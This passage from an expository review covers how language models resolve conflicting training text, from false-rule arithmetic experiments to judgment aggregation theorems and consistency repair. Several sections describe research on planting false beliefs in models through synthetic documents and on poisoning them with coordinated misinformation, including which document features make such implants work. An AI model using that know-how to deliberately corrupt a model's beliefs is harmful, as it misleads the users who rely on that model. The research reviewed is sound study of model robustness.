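The one exception was a separate experiment with a false rule of a different design, which used a single fixed constant. The right answer had a share of 55.6 per cent at 86 million parameters and 63.0 per cent at 12 million in that experiment. Krestnikov has no explanation for why training disadvantaged this false rule and not the others.

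The correct claims also had no advantage over the false rules in ordinary prose. Krestnikov altered *Wikipedia* paragraphs by always replacing a given name with the same other name, and trained networks on an equal mix of original and altered paragraphs. The networks preferred the original paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs.

### Compression or predictability

Krestnikov had begun with a theory about compression. The pretraining penalty measures how many bits it would take to store the text if the network's predictions were used to compress it. A few rules of algebra cover every correct solution, while random errors have to be stored one at a time. A coherent false system is about as compact as the true one, so on this theory training favours truth only when the errors are incoherent, and favours it more the less coherent they are.

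The simple comparison seemed to confirm this. When Krestnikov increased the number of false rules from one to ten and had the program pick one at random for each problem, the share of pairs in which the smallest network preferred the right answer rose from 47 to 88 per cent. But the right answer's share of the probability fell from 47.9 to 38.7 per cent. With ten rules, the network couldn't predict which wrong answer would appear and divided its probability among them, so the right answer was more often the more probable of the pair. An experiment that made a single false rule longer, by giving it up to 64 constants, had a similar result. The right answer did better against the one wrong answer in the text but no better against all possible wrong answers together.

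In the latest version of the paper, Krestnikov withdrew the claims that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false system's description and that networks of every size favour truth over random error. The paper now offers compression only as an interpretation of the difference between random and coherent errors, and the experiments do not establish that compression causes this difference.

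The right answer's share did depend on whether the network could predict the error. In the experiment in the last row of the table, each false answer to a multiplication problem was the true product plus an offset from a fixed list of ten, and the last digit of one of the numbers determined which offset. The networks partly learned this pattern, and the right answer's share fell to about 43 per cent. When the offset depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49 per cent at 474 million parameters. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the network never learned the pattern, and the share was 55 per cent, the same as for random errors.

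The right answer was still more likely than the particular wrong answer that the text used, by 65 per cent to 35, so the 43 per cent doesn't show a preference for falsehood. These figures imply that the right answer had roughly 43 per cent of the probability, the text's wrong answer about a quarter, and wrong answers that the text never gave to that problem about a third. The network may have moved towards the false system, or it may just have been worse at multiplication. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the texts with random and predictable errors contained different problems, and the networks trained on them may not have become equally good at arithmetic.

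All of this evidence comes from formal mathematics and from networks far smaller than commercial ones. The largest completed less than one full pass through their training text, and Krestnikov trained only two of each kind. Design may matter as well as size. With random errors, a 413-million-parameter network built like GPT-2 had a share of 51.2 per cent, barely above chance, while a newer design of almost the same size reached 56.8 per cent.

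The test is also hard to repeat on ordinary language, where nobody can list all the ways of being wrong. Krestnikov could list about 2,800 wrong names of the right type for *Wikipedia* paragraphs with a single replaced name. But even a network trained only on the original paragraphs gave the correct name a share of 5.6 per cent, so the measure cannot show preference there.

### Repetition, agreement and style

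Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested how contradictory text affects models that already know a good deal. They continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the text gave the true answer (the cheetah) and some a false one (the tiger). When 10 per cent of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. They gave it 27 to 33 per cent of the time when half the text was false, and over 55 per cent of the time when at least 90 per cent was false.

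About 30 per cent of the answers matched neither version, so with equal amounts of true and false text the true answer kept a modest lead. That lead probably comes from what the models had learned before the experiment. Their answers often stayed stable for a long period and then switched rapidly. When all the text was false, the models began to shift after about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

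Merely repeating a false claim in training can change a model's direct answer while having much less effect on its answers to related questions. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 statements of each false claim, such as "The capital of France is Berlin." When tested directly, the models favoured the false capital over the true one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time. The researchers also asked the models yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and used a fixed rule to pick a capital from seven such answers. This method picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did for models trained on true statements.

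The rule for picking a capital can correct one wrong answer in seven, which hides some of the damage. But even on single questions, the smallest model favoured the group with the false capital on only 42 per cent of boards, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models trained on the truth. A model can evidently learn to complete "The capital of France is" with "Berlin" while most of its other answers about France stay the same.

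A model absorbs a claim more deeply when it is trained on varied documents that support each other. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one language model write 40,000 documents for each of 24 false claims, then trained another, mostly Llama 3.3 70B, on them. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and described a world in which the claim was true. After training, the model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and it often defended such claims in debate with another model.

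To find out which features of the documents mattered, Slocum and colleagues started with poor ones, which contradicted the intended story in places, supported it vaguely and contained giveaways such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story helped a great deal, as did stating the story more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less, and the apparent credibility of the people and institutions they named made little difference.

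They also varied the number of document types while keeping the total at 40,000 documents. Variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, for which paraphrases of a single description worked about as well. It made a large difference when the model had to use the claim in another task. This fits the result with the capitals, where the training text repeated one fact in a few forms and the change stayed shallow.

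A model's prior knowledge limits how easily training can make it believe a false claim. Models came to believe most false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but less plausible claims needed more. The probability a model gave a claim before this training predicted much of the variation in how strongly it believed the claim afterwards. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. However, Churina and colleagues found that common, concrete facts were easier to overwrite than specialised ones.

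Style has an effect too, at least in older models. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting biographies in different styles, with equal numbers of texts for each. After training, Llama 2 gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novelistic version in 63.9 per cent of comparisons, and than the social media version in 60.7 per cent. It gave the version in correctly spelled texts a higher probability than the one in badly spelled texts in 59.5 per cent. Mass splitting can't explain these figures, because each style supplied just one version of each fact. The wording of the test can't explain them either, since the newspaper version's advantage was about the same when the test sentences were in the style of a novel. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers grew with model size.

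Li and colleagues suspected that networks favour formal text because it usually agrees with other text, so they tried to create a preference where none existed. They attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added neutral texts that mostly agreed with one group. The model came to favour that group's version even for people who had no neutral texts. As in the small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained, the advantage came from agreeing with the majority rather than from being correct.

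### Scattered errors, shared misconceptions and coordinated falsehood

Scattered errors do the least harm, mainly because of mass splitting, in which probability is divided among many wrong answers. This makes a preference for truth harder to measure, but it helps someone who only wants the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues consider a single source that gives the right answer except when it chooses at random. If it chooses at random 90 per cent of the time from 100 possible answers, the right answer has a probability of 0.109 and each wrong one 0.009. A network that learns this distribution and always gives its most probable answer will always be right.

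Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, found a similar result with many sources. They simulated 100 experts writing about fictional people and places. Each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts, and their errors were independent. A small network trained on their texts was right over 80 per cent of the time when it always chose the most probable answer, but only about 20 per cent of the time when it sampled at temperature 1. So its degrees of belief were far too low, and if it had reported them honestly, it would have expressed little confidence in answers that were mostly correct.

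A shared misconception doesn't split. Everyone who holds it gives the same wrong answer, so the outcome depends mostly on how much each side writes. In Krestnikov's smallest networks, when the coherent false system supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, its answer was more probable than the right one in 72 per cent of pairs. When it supplied 80 per cent, the figure was 90 per cent. (These figures count pairs. A network that matched frequencies perfectly would prefer the false answer in every pair as soon as it supplied more than half the text.)

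The truth can still win against a common misconception if those who know the subject write more about it. Suppose that on some question sources a and b give right answers with probabilities r(a) and r(b), and that the network gives them weights g(a) and g(b), which sum to one. A little algebra shows that

network's accuracy = average of r(a) and r(b) + ½ (r(a) − r(b)) (g(a) − g(b))

The last term is positive when the better source on that question also has the greater weight. Abreu and colleagues prove that the network can beat both sources without lowering the temperature only if this term is positive on average over the questions. They also simulated experts who knew 1 or 10 per cent of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough such experts, the network was highly accurate. Lawyers write more about the law than other people do, but many people write most about subjects they are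 wrong about, and the term is negative for those subjects.

A coordinated falsehood is a deliberately designed misconception. Its documents can agree on the details, repeat the central claim directly and approach it from many angles, which are the features that worked best for Slocum and colleagues. Tian and Rizoiu studied a real case from the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 they had charged over fires they believed were lit deliberately. Facebook posts misreported this as the arrest of 183 arsonists.

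The researchers trained a model on 100 passages of such posts, which made up less than 2 per cent of the text in that round of training. Afterwards, 15 of the model's 36 answers about the fires claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on unrelated text. Thirteen of those 15 answered prompts that didn't mention arson. The models learned the story from posts with the misleading wording even when those posts gave the correct count of 24. They often repeated the story without the number, so a fact-checker who asked only for the number could easily miss the story.

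Filters that look for messy or inconsistent text would also miss a falsehood like this, and might remove honest sources that disagree about details. Checking claims against something outside the false story may work better. When Krestnikov extended the problems with steps that checked results from the false rules against other calculations, the smallest networks preferred the right answer in 71 per cent of pairs, up from 47. The rise was smaller at 86 million parameters, from 51 to 61 per cent. However, these figures compare the right answer with a single wrong one. Krestnikov has not measured the right answer's share against all the wrong answers, so mass splitting may account for some of the gain.

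## Why voting claim by claim yields contradictions, and which rules avoid it

Majority voting on each claim gave the three climate experts a contradictory result. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that no method of counting votes on each claim separately, including one with a higher threshold, can treat sources and claims equally and still give complete, consistent answers in every case.

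### The impossibility theorem

The theorem concerns aggregation rules, which are functions from the judgments of many sources to one set of judgments. The claims to judge, known as the agenda, must include two logically unrelated claims p and q, the claim "p and q", and the denial of each. There are at least two sources. Every source accepts either the claim or its denial each time, never both, and accepts whatever follows from its other judgments. The rule has to meet four conditions:

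| Condition | What the rule must do | What this asks of a model that learns from text |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Give a result for every possible combination of such judgments | Cope with whatever its authors happen to believe |
| Collective rationality | Give a result that is complete and consistent | Have a yes or no for every question, with no contradictions |
| Anonymity | Give the same result if the sources swap places | Count a medical handbook no more than a forum post |
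| Systematicity | Decide each claim only by who accepts that claim, with the same test for all claims | Ignore what authors say about the gas when judging the ice, and hold both to one standard |

No rule meets all four. The proof is short. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters matters, so the rule has to treat two claims alike if they have equally many supporters. Now take these three sources:

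| | p | q | p and q | not (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Source 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Source 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The claims p, q and "not (p and q)" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all of them or none. Accepting all of them is a contradiction. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "p and q" while denying p, which is also a contradiction. The argument extends to any larger odd number of sources by adding them in pairs, one that accepts both p and q and one that denies both, because each pair adds one supporter to each of the three tied claims. An even number of sources can split equally over "p and q", and then the rule has to accept both the claim and its denial, or neither.

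The argument doesn't assume a majority threshold, so a rule that requires two thirds fails as well. The same proof covers the climate experts, because p, "if p then q" and "not q" have two supporters each. Unlike these sources, real authors contradict themselves and have no view on most subjects, but a rule that can handle real authors must also handle sources like these.

The theorem covers only yes/no judgments, so it applies to a model when the model rounds its probabilities to definite answers. A network that matches frequencies and then gives its most probable answer comes close to systematicity, because its answer on a claim depends mostly on the text about that claim. It also generalises from similar contexts, so text about one claim can affect its answer on another. This doesn't guarantee that the answers will be consistent.

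### Why dropping anonymity isn't enough

A handbook deserves more weight than a forum post, but giving up anonymity to allow this is not enough to solve the problem. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) reviews later theorems that show why. One of them drops anonymity and also lets the rule use a different test for each claim. It keeps only the part of systematicity called independence, which says that the verdict on a claim depends only on the sources' judgments of that claim. It also requires the rule to adopt any set of judgments that all the sources share. If the agenda has enough logical connections, every rule that meets these conditions, along with universal domain and collective rationality, is a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one fixed source on every claim.

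"Enough" means that the agenda meets two conditions. First, one can get from any claim on the agenda to any other by a chain of deductions, using further claims on the agenda as extra premises. Second, the agenda contains a minimal contradiction, which is a set of claims that can't all be true but could be if any one were removed. Denying some even number of the claims in this set must make it consistent. Comparisons of height among three or more people meet both conditions, so the theorem applies to the tennis players in Betz and Richardson's experiments. Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, in which voters rank candidates, is a special case.

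In the proof, a group of sources is decisive for a claim if the rule accepts the claim whenever every source in the group accepts it and every other source rejects it. Because of the logical connections between claims, the same groups are decisive for every claim, and adding sources to a decisive group leaves it decisive. Suppose groups G and H are both decisive, and take the claims "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than a".

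| | a taller than b | b taller than c | c taller than a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of both G and H | yes | yes | no |
| Other members of G | yes | no | yes |
| Everyone else | no | yes | yes |

When everyone in the decisive group G says that a is taller than b, and everyone in the decisive group H says that b is taller than c, the rule accepts both claims. It must then deny that c is taller than a, even if the only people who deny it are those who belong to both groups. The overlap of two decisive groups is therefore also decisive, and taking overlaps repeatedly leads to a smallest decisive group. If this group had two members and they disagreed about a claim, neither would be decisive alone, and the rule could accept neither the claim nor its denial. The smallest decisive group therefore has only one member, the dictator.

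This result doesn't apply to the agenda of p, q and "p and q", because its claims aren't connected enough. For that agenda, a rule that accepts a claim only if every source accepts it, and denies it otherwise, is always consistent and has no dictator. But a single sceptic can block any claim, and the rule breaks systematicity because it requires unanimity to accept a claim but only one vote to deny it.

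### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting can't produce a contradiction if every possible contradiction comes down to a conflict between two claims. For example, Matt Garman and Andy Jassy can't both be the chief executive of Amazon Web Services today. If a majority of sources named Garman and a majority named Jassy, at least one source would have named both men, contradicting itself. But three majorities may have no member in common, as in the example of the climate experts. Grandi (2018) proves in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that majority voting avoids contradictions exactly when the logical links between claims can be written as a list of conditions that each mention at most two claims.

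With more complicated links between claims, whether majority voting stays consistent depends on how the sources disagree. Suppose the sources can be ordered in a line so that, for every claim, those that accept it are on one side and those that reject it are on the other. If the number of sources is odd, the middle one is always in the majority, so the majority view on every claim is that source's view, which is consistent. The climate experts can't be ordered this way. Expert 3 alone rejects p, Expert 2 alone rejects "if p then q", and Expert 1 alone accepts q, so all three would have to be at an end of the line, which has only two ends. Opinions on a familiar left-right question may fit such an order well enough. But a developer can't choose how sources disagree, and removing sources until the rest fit would discard dissent that might be right.

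Adding sources doesn't always make a contradiction less likely. In *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, Liu and Xia (2021) studied the greatest chance of a contradiction when sources' judgments vary randomly around set tendencies. Under mild assumptions, that chance is zero, shrinks exponentially as sources are added, shrinks like one over the square root of their number, or doesn't shrink. If every new source is equally likely to agree with Expert 1, 2 or 3, then with many sources about two thirds will accept p, two thirds will accept "if p then q", and two thirds will reject q, so a contradiction is almost certain.

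### Letting some claims settle others

List considers giving up independence the most compelling way to avoid the contradictions. Courts do this through premise-based voting when judges vote on whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it, then derive the verdict from those two votes. A majority of the climate experts accepts each of the premises p and "if p then q", so the model accepts q, although two of the three experts reject it.

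In conclusion-based voting, the sources vote only on q. The model then rejects q and takes no view on the other claims. It could tell a user that the Arctic won't be free of ice, but it couldn't answer a question about the gas.

Premise-based voting is a special case of a sequential priority rule, which takes the claims in a fixed order and adopts the majority view of each one unless earlier decisions rule that view out. For the climate experts, the order decides everything:

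| Claims decided first | p | if p then q | q | Result matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and "if p then q" | accept | accept | accept (derived) | Expert 1 |
| p and q | accept | reject (derived) | reject | Expert 2 |
| "if p then q" and q | reject (derived) | accept | reject | Expert 3 |

All three results are consistent, and each overrules a majority on one claim. In a contract case, the law determines which questions come first. Ordinary text has no such order, and as List and Pettit point out, one person's premise may be another's conclusion. Someone confident in the climate models would infer from the greenhouse gas that the ice won't survive, while someone confident that the ice will survive would conclude that the models are wrong.

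Premise-based voting can even lead to a conclusion that every source rejects. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. One worker doubts the danger is serious, another doubts the guard would work, and the third can't afford the loss, so all three oppose the purchase. But each premise passes two to one, so under premise-based voting they buy the guard.

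Giving up independence also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the premises are p and "if p then q". Expert 3 could get q rejected by pretending to agree with Expert 2, because "if p then q" would then lose its majority. Similarly, someone who wanted a model to reject a conclusion could publish false text about its premises on the web, and readers might be less likely to notice the motive than if the text were about the conclusion itself.

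### Thresholds and abstention

A high acceptance threshold prevents contradictions if the model may leave claims undecided. Let k be the number of claims in the largest minimal contradiction on the agenda. List shows that the accepted claims are always consistent if the model accepts a claim only when more than (k − 1)/k of the sources accept it.

To see why, suppose the model accepted every claim in a minimal contradiction. The set has at most k claims, and fewer than 1/k of the sources reject each one. Even if no source rejected more than one claim, the sources rejecting a claim would make up less than the whole group. At least one source would therefore accept the entire set, which is impossible because each source is consistent.

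The largest minimal contradiction in the climate example is p, "if p then q" and "not q", so k = 3 and the threshold is two thirds. Exactly two thirds of the experts accept each claim, which isn't enough, so the model stays undecided about all three. If 70 of 100 experts instead accepted p and 70 accepted "if p then q", at least 40 would accept both, and therefore q. At most 60 could then reject q, too few to pass the threshold. The model would accept the two premises but might leave q undecided, even though it follows from them. The model could also accept whatever follows from the claims it accepts and stay consistent, but it might then assert q with only 40 per cent support.

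This method works for a small agenda but not for a whole corpus, because k gets too large. Suppose the claims about the 200 tennis players are that player 1 is taller than player 2, player 2 is taller than player 3, and so on up to player 200, who is taller than player 1. These 200 claims can't all be true, but any 199 of them can, so k is 200 and the threshold is 99.5 per cent. With a lower threshold, all 200 claims could be accepted, because each would have exactly 99.5 per cent support if 200 authors each rejected a different one.

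An encyclopedia might contain a million unrelated statements and, in its preface, the claim that at least one of them is wrong. Together these 1,000,001 claims form a minimal contradiction. If the threshold for accepting a claim were high enough to rule out this contradiction, a single critic among a million sources could block any of the claims. Most claims on the web have a higher proportion of critics than that. A developer could apply a lower threshold within one topic at a time, but claims from different topics might then contradict each other.

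Suppose the model may abstain, but still judges each claim independently and must accept everything that follows from its other judgments. On a richly connected agenda, the only rules left are close to dictatorships. These rules, called oligarchies, choose a fixed group of sources and accept exactly what all its members agree on. A model could treat ten good encyclopedias this way, but any one of them could veto any claim.

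A model may abstain because its sources have no opinion or because they disagree, and the difference matters when new evidence arrives. Maynard-Zhang and Lehmann (2003), in *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, give the example of a group choosing between two films. If nobody minds which they watch, they may as well follow a passer-by who prefers one, but if they are divided, the passer-by's opinion shouldn't settle the matter. Their system records conflict separately from lack of opinion. It follows the most reliable sources, uses less reliable ones where the better sources have no opinion, and records a conflict where equally reliable sources disagree. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the result no longer has to be a complete ranking.

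The drawback is that conflicts spread. If sources disagree about whether a is likelier than b, and about whether b is likelier than c, the system also records a conflict between a and c, even if all the sources agree about that pair.

### The nearest consistent view

Distance-based rules select the consistent set of judgments closest to the sources' judgments overall. The simplest measure counts the claims on which two sets of judgments differ. Any two of the climate experts disagree about two claims, so adopting one expert's view gives a total distance of four. The only other consistent view is that p is false while "if p then q" and q are true, and its total is five, so the three experts' views tie.

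Suppose instead that three experts hold Expert 1's view, two hold Expert 2's and two hold Expert 3's. Expert 1's view now has a total distance of eight, and the others have ten or more, so the model accepts all three claims. Majorities of five to two support p and "if p then q", but the majority against q is four to three. The rule overrules the narrowest majority, which is sensible if nobody can say which claims are premises.

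These rules come from belief merging, a branch of computer science that studies how to combine databases that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives an example with four experts and four vaccines. Two experts say that vaccines A and B work for people over 65. A third says that D works but A doesn't. The fourth says that A works, and that C works if B does.

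An older approach, called combination, collects all these statements and removes as few as possible to restore consistency. Removing either opinion about A is enough, so combination can't decide whether A works, even though three experts are on one side and only one is on the other. The result also depends on phrasing, which would be a serious flaw in a system that learns from ordinary prose. If one source says "A works" and "B works" in separate sentences and another says "B doesn't work", the claim about A always survives. If the first source says "A and B work" in one sentence, the claim about A may be removed along with the claim about B.

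Distance-based merging avoids both problems. For each possible state of the world, it counts the fewest changes that would make that state fit what each expert said, adds up the counts, and picks the state with the lowest total. The state in which all four vaccines work has a total of one, because only the expert who doubts A is wrong, and only about one claim. Every other state has a total of at least two. The merged view therefore includes the claim that C works, which no expert stated outright but which follows from what different experts said about B. Unlike the vote ratios in Betz and Richardson's experiments, this method doesn't count silence as half a vote, but it does treat the sources as equally reliable.

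### Which rule finds the truth

A consistent set of answers can still be false. Suppose three judges are deciding whether "p and q" is true, where p and q are independent premises. The judges decide independently, and each is right about each premise 70 per cent of the time.

If both premises are true, a majority of the three judges is right about any one premise with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. Premise-based voting reaches the right conclusion if the majority is right about both, which has probability 0.784², or about 0.61. In conclusion-based voting, each judge accepts "p and q" with probability 0.7², or 0.49, so a majority accepts it with probability 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, also about 0.49.

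If both premises are false, conclusion-based voting does better instead. Premise-based voting then goes wrong only if majorities are mistaken about both premises, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.216², or 0.95. A single judge wrongly accepts the conclusion with probability 0.09, and a majority does so with probability 0.02, so conclusion-based voting is right with probability 0.98.

| Truth of the premises | Right conclusion, voting on premises | Right conclusion, voting on the conclusion |
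|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| One true, one false | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Both false | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Voting on the conclusion favours rejection, since a judge who doubts either premise votes no. This helps when "no" is the right answer. If the four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, the two methods are almost equally reliable, at 0.807 and 0.809. Rabinowicz and Bovens, in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, likewise find that voting on the conclusion is sometimes more reliable if only the conclusion matters, although voting on the premises usually does better.

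With 1,001 judges of the same quality and two true premises, premise-based voting is almost certain to be right, but the chance that a majority accepts the conclusion falls to about 0.26. This happens because each judge is right about the conclusion slightly less than half the time, so adding judges makes a wrong majority more likely.

A model usually has to get the reasons right too, because users ask follow-up questions. *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2012) proves that premise-based voting is the best rule for this purpose among those with no built-in preference for accepting or rejecting a premise. The proof assumes that the sources judge independently and all have the same probability, above one half, of being right about each premise. The three judges get both premises right 61 per cent of the time if they vote on the premises separately.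 They do so about 57 per cent of the time if they instead adopt the most common complete view, and follow the first judge when all three differ. Hartmann and Sprenger also find that the difference between these rules is often small. But voting on complete views would hardly work for a language model, because no two authors write about all the same claims.

### Numbers instead of yes or no

Many claims in a corpus are about quantities, and Dietrich and List show that these claims have the same problem. In their example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the product of the other two.

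| | Output per worker (euros) | Workers | GDP (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116,000 | 25 million | 2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | 87,000 | 39 million | 3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,756 billion |
| Median | 106,000 | 26 million | 2,900 billion |
| Average | 103,000 | 30 million | 3,016 billion |

Each expert's figures multiply correctly. But multiplying the medians of the first two columns gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, and multiplying the averages gives 3,090 billion, so neither of the last two rows is consistent. A language model that always gives its most probable figure follows another rule, choosing the most common answer to each question, and its answers can be inconsistent too.

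Dietrich and List prove that if the variables are connected in groups of three or more, no rule can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must again accept all consistent inputs, give consistent results and treat the sources equally, and it must judge each variable independently. If the sources form two camps, the rule must adopt the same camp's estimate after the camps swap estimates. And if a source changes its estimate to match the collective one, the collective estimate must not change. Averages fail this last condition. If half the sources give 10 and half give 20, the average is 15, but it rises if a source that gave 10 switches to 15.

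Dietrich and List show that a rule that always works can be proof against strategic lying only if it judges variables independently and passes the switching test. No rule can therefore resist lying and also be consistent, treat the sources equally and treat the two camps alike. A source that thinks an average is too low can raise it by exaggerating, but a source whose estimate is already above the median cannot raise the median by going higher.

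This is one reason Dietrich and List favour the median. A few absurd figures hardly affect it. Most sources will give a figure at least as high as the median, and most will give one at least as low. It also works for grades and verbal scales, which have no average. Francis Galton reported in 1907 that when about 800 visitors to a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

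The median becomes almost certain to be right as the number of sources grows, if sources err independently and with the same probabilities, and each has less than a 50% chance of guessing too high and less than a 50% chance of guessing too low. Contradictions then disappear too, because true claims don't contradict each other. Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic, since shared evidence can mislead all the sources at once. Under weaker assumptions, adding sources still improves accuracy, but only up to a limit.

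We can make the medians consistent by treating some variables as premises and calculating the others from them. Taking the medians for output per worker and number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion, which reproduces Expert 3's forecast. Taking the medians for GDP and number of workers instead gives an output per worker of about 111,500 euros rather than 106,000. An economist may have a good reason to start from particular variables, but in a system as interconnected as the economy or the climate, there may be no clear starting point.

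### What a developer can give up

Consistency is worth keeping, because a model that contradicts itself gives users no basis for a decision. Universal domain is hard to give up, since the developer doesn't control what people write. The rule should give up anonymity if some sources are more reliable than others, but it must also give up another condition to solve the problem.

Independence is the hardest condition to justify. What authors say about greenhouse gases is evidence about the ice, and a rule that ignores it discards information. The main objection to dropping independence is that sources could then manipulate the result, which is a real concern with public text. But independence offers only limited protection, since the coordinated posts about arson in Australia worked by repeating the central claim directly.

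A model can also give up completeness more easily than a court can, because a court has to reach a verdict, while a model can usually tell the user that its sources disagree. The best compromise is probably to derive conclusions from premises where the logical connections are clear, and to abstain where the connections are unclear and the sources are divided.

Even so, a developer couldn't apply these rules to everything a model has learned. With 300 yes/no claims, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of answers, too many to check one by one. Checking whether a set of logical claims is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Computer programs often solve large problems anyway, but they need the claims in formal logic, and a corpus contains millions of claims in ordinary language with most of their connections unstated. Thresholds need only counting,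 but someone still has to recognise when two authors make the same claim in different words. In practice, these rules suit small groups of claims, such as the answers to a few related questions.

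## Repairing contradictions after training

A developer can also train a model as usual and repair the contradictions afterwards. This means finding claims that conflict, deciding which of them to change, and changing either the model's parameters or only the answers it gives. Deciding which claims to change is the hard part, because a contradiction shows that at least one of the claims is false but not which one.

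### Training a network on its own conclusions

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson also tried to repair the networks they had trained on rankings of tennis players. They borrowed the method of reflective equilibrium from the philosophers Nelson Goodman and John Rawls. Someone who follows it compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases, adjusts whichever seems weaker, and continues until they fit together. Betz and Richardson kept the outline of this method, making many small corrections, each starting from a few beliefs.

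Each of their 120 networks went through four separate runs of 600 rounds. A round had four steps:

1. A program samples 200 claims that the network strongly believes and uses each one as the opening of a text.
2. The network continues each opening in five ways.
3. The program drops malformed sentences and keeps only texts that have at least six good sentences and rank in the top 15 per cent by the network's own scoring.
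4. The program hides the words "taller" and "shorter" in those texts and trains the network to restore them.

The correction comes from the network's tendency, learned from its training texts, to draw conclusions from what it has already written. Nothing in the loop checks whether the texts are consistent. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 to "a is taller than b", 0.9 to "b is taller than c" and 0.7 to "c is taller than a". Starting from the first claim, it may write the second and then conclude that a is taller than c, although it gives that conclusion only 0.3 when asked directly. Training on this text raises the 0.3 and so lowers the 0.7. Betz and Richardson found that the networks sometimes wrote sentences they rated improbable, and that their sentences followed from earlier ones far more often than they contradicted them.

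In societies of 15 authors who disagreed widely and compared only nearby players, the networks broke the transitivity rule in about 15 per cent of cases before self-training and under 4 per cent after it. Networks put through the same loop with texts from the original corpus showed no comparable improvement, so extra training alone doesn't explain the change.

A network could also satisfy the rule by giving every claim a probability of 0.5. Overconfident networks became much less confident at first, often too much so, but their confidence then grew again while violations continued to fall. Their beliefs changed most in the early rounds and then seemed to settle. Among societies of 25 authors, networks trained on the most diverse opinions finished with fewer violations than networks trained on authors who largely agreed. Diversity makes facts harder to memorise, but the network can still learn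 how arguments are structured.

The artificial language made this easier because it had only a few logical rules and its writers constantly spelled out their inferences, which people rarely do in ordinary prose. The invented players also had no real heights, so the experiment can't show whether the repaired beliefs were closer to the truth.

### Correcting the answers with a solver

An older approach leaves the network unchanged and corrects its answers with a separate program. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) collected a network's yes/no answers, each weighted by the network's confidence, along with weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". Each changed answer or broken rule adds its weight to a penalty, and a weighted MaxSAT solver finds the set of answers with the smallest total penalty. This resembles the distance-based rules for merging experts'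 opinions, except that all the opinions come from one model.

The table shows two small cases with invented weights. The rules for the pine are that trees are plants and that no plant is a vertebrate. The rules for the whale are that fish have gills and that no fish is a mammal. Each rule has a weight of 1.

| Claim | Model's answer | Weight | Solver's answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pine is a tree | yes | 0.9 | yes | yes |
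| A pine is a plant | yes | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| A pine is a vertebrate | yes | 0.6 | no | no |
| A whale is a fish | yes | 0.9 | yes | no |
| A whale has gills | no | 0.4 | yes | no |
| A whale is a mammal | yes | 0.4 | no | yes |

Leaving the answers about the pine unchanged breaks one rule, for a penalty of 1. Denying that a pine is a plant carries a penalty of 0.8, plus another 1 because the model still calls it a tree. Denying that it is a tree as well lowers the total from 1.8 to 1.7. Denying instead that a pine is a vertebrate has the smallest penalty, 0.6, and happens to be correct.

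In the whale example, the model's only false answer is also its most confident one. Correcting it would incur a penalty of 0.9, while changing the two true answers incurs a total penalty of only 0.8, so the solver changes the true ones. The three answers are then consistent, but all of them are false.

Kassner and colleagues tested their system on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, using Macaw, then a strong question-answering model. The solver raised the share of applicable rules that the answers satisfied from 72.5 to 96.0 per cent. It also raised accuracy from 69.3 to 85.8, measured by F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true claims that get a "yes".

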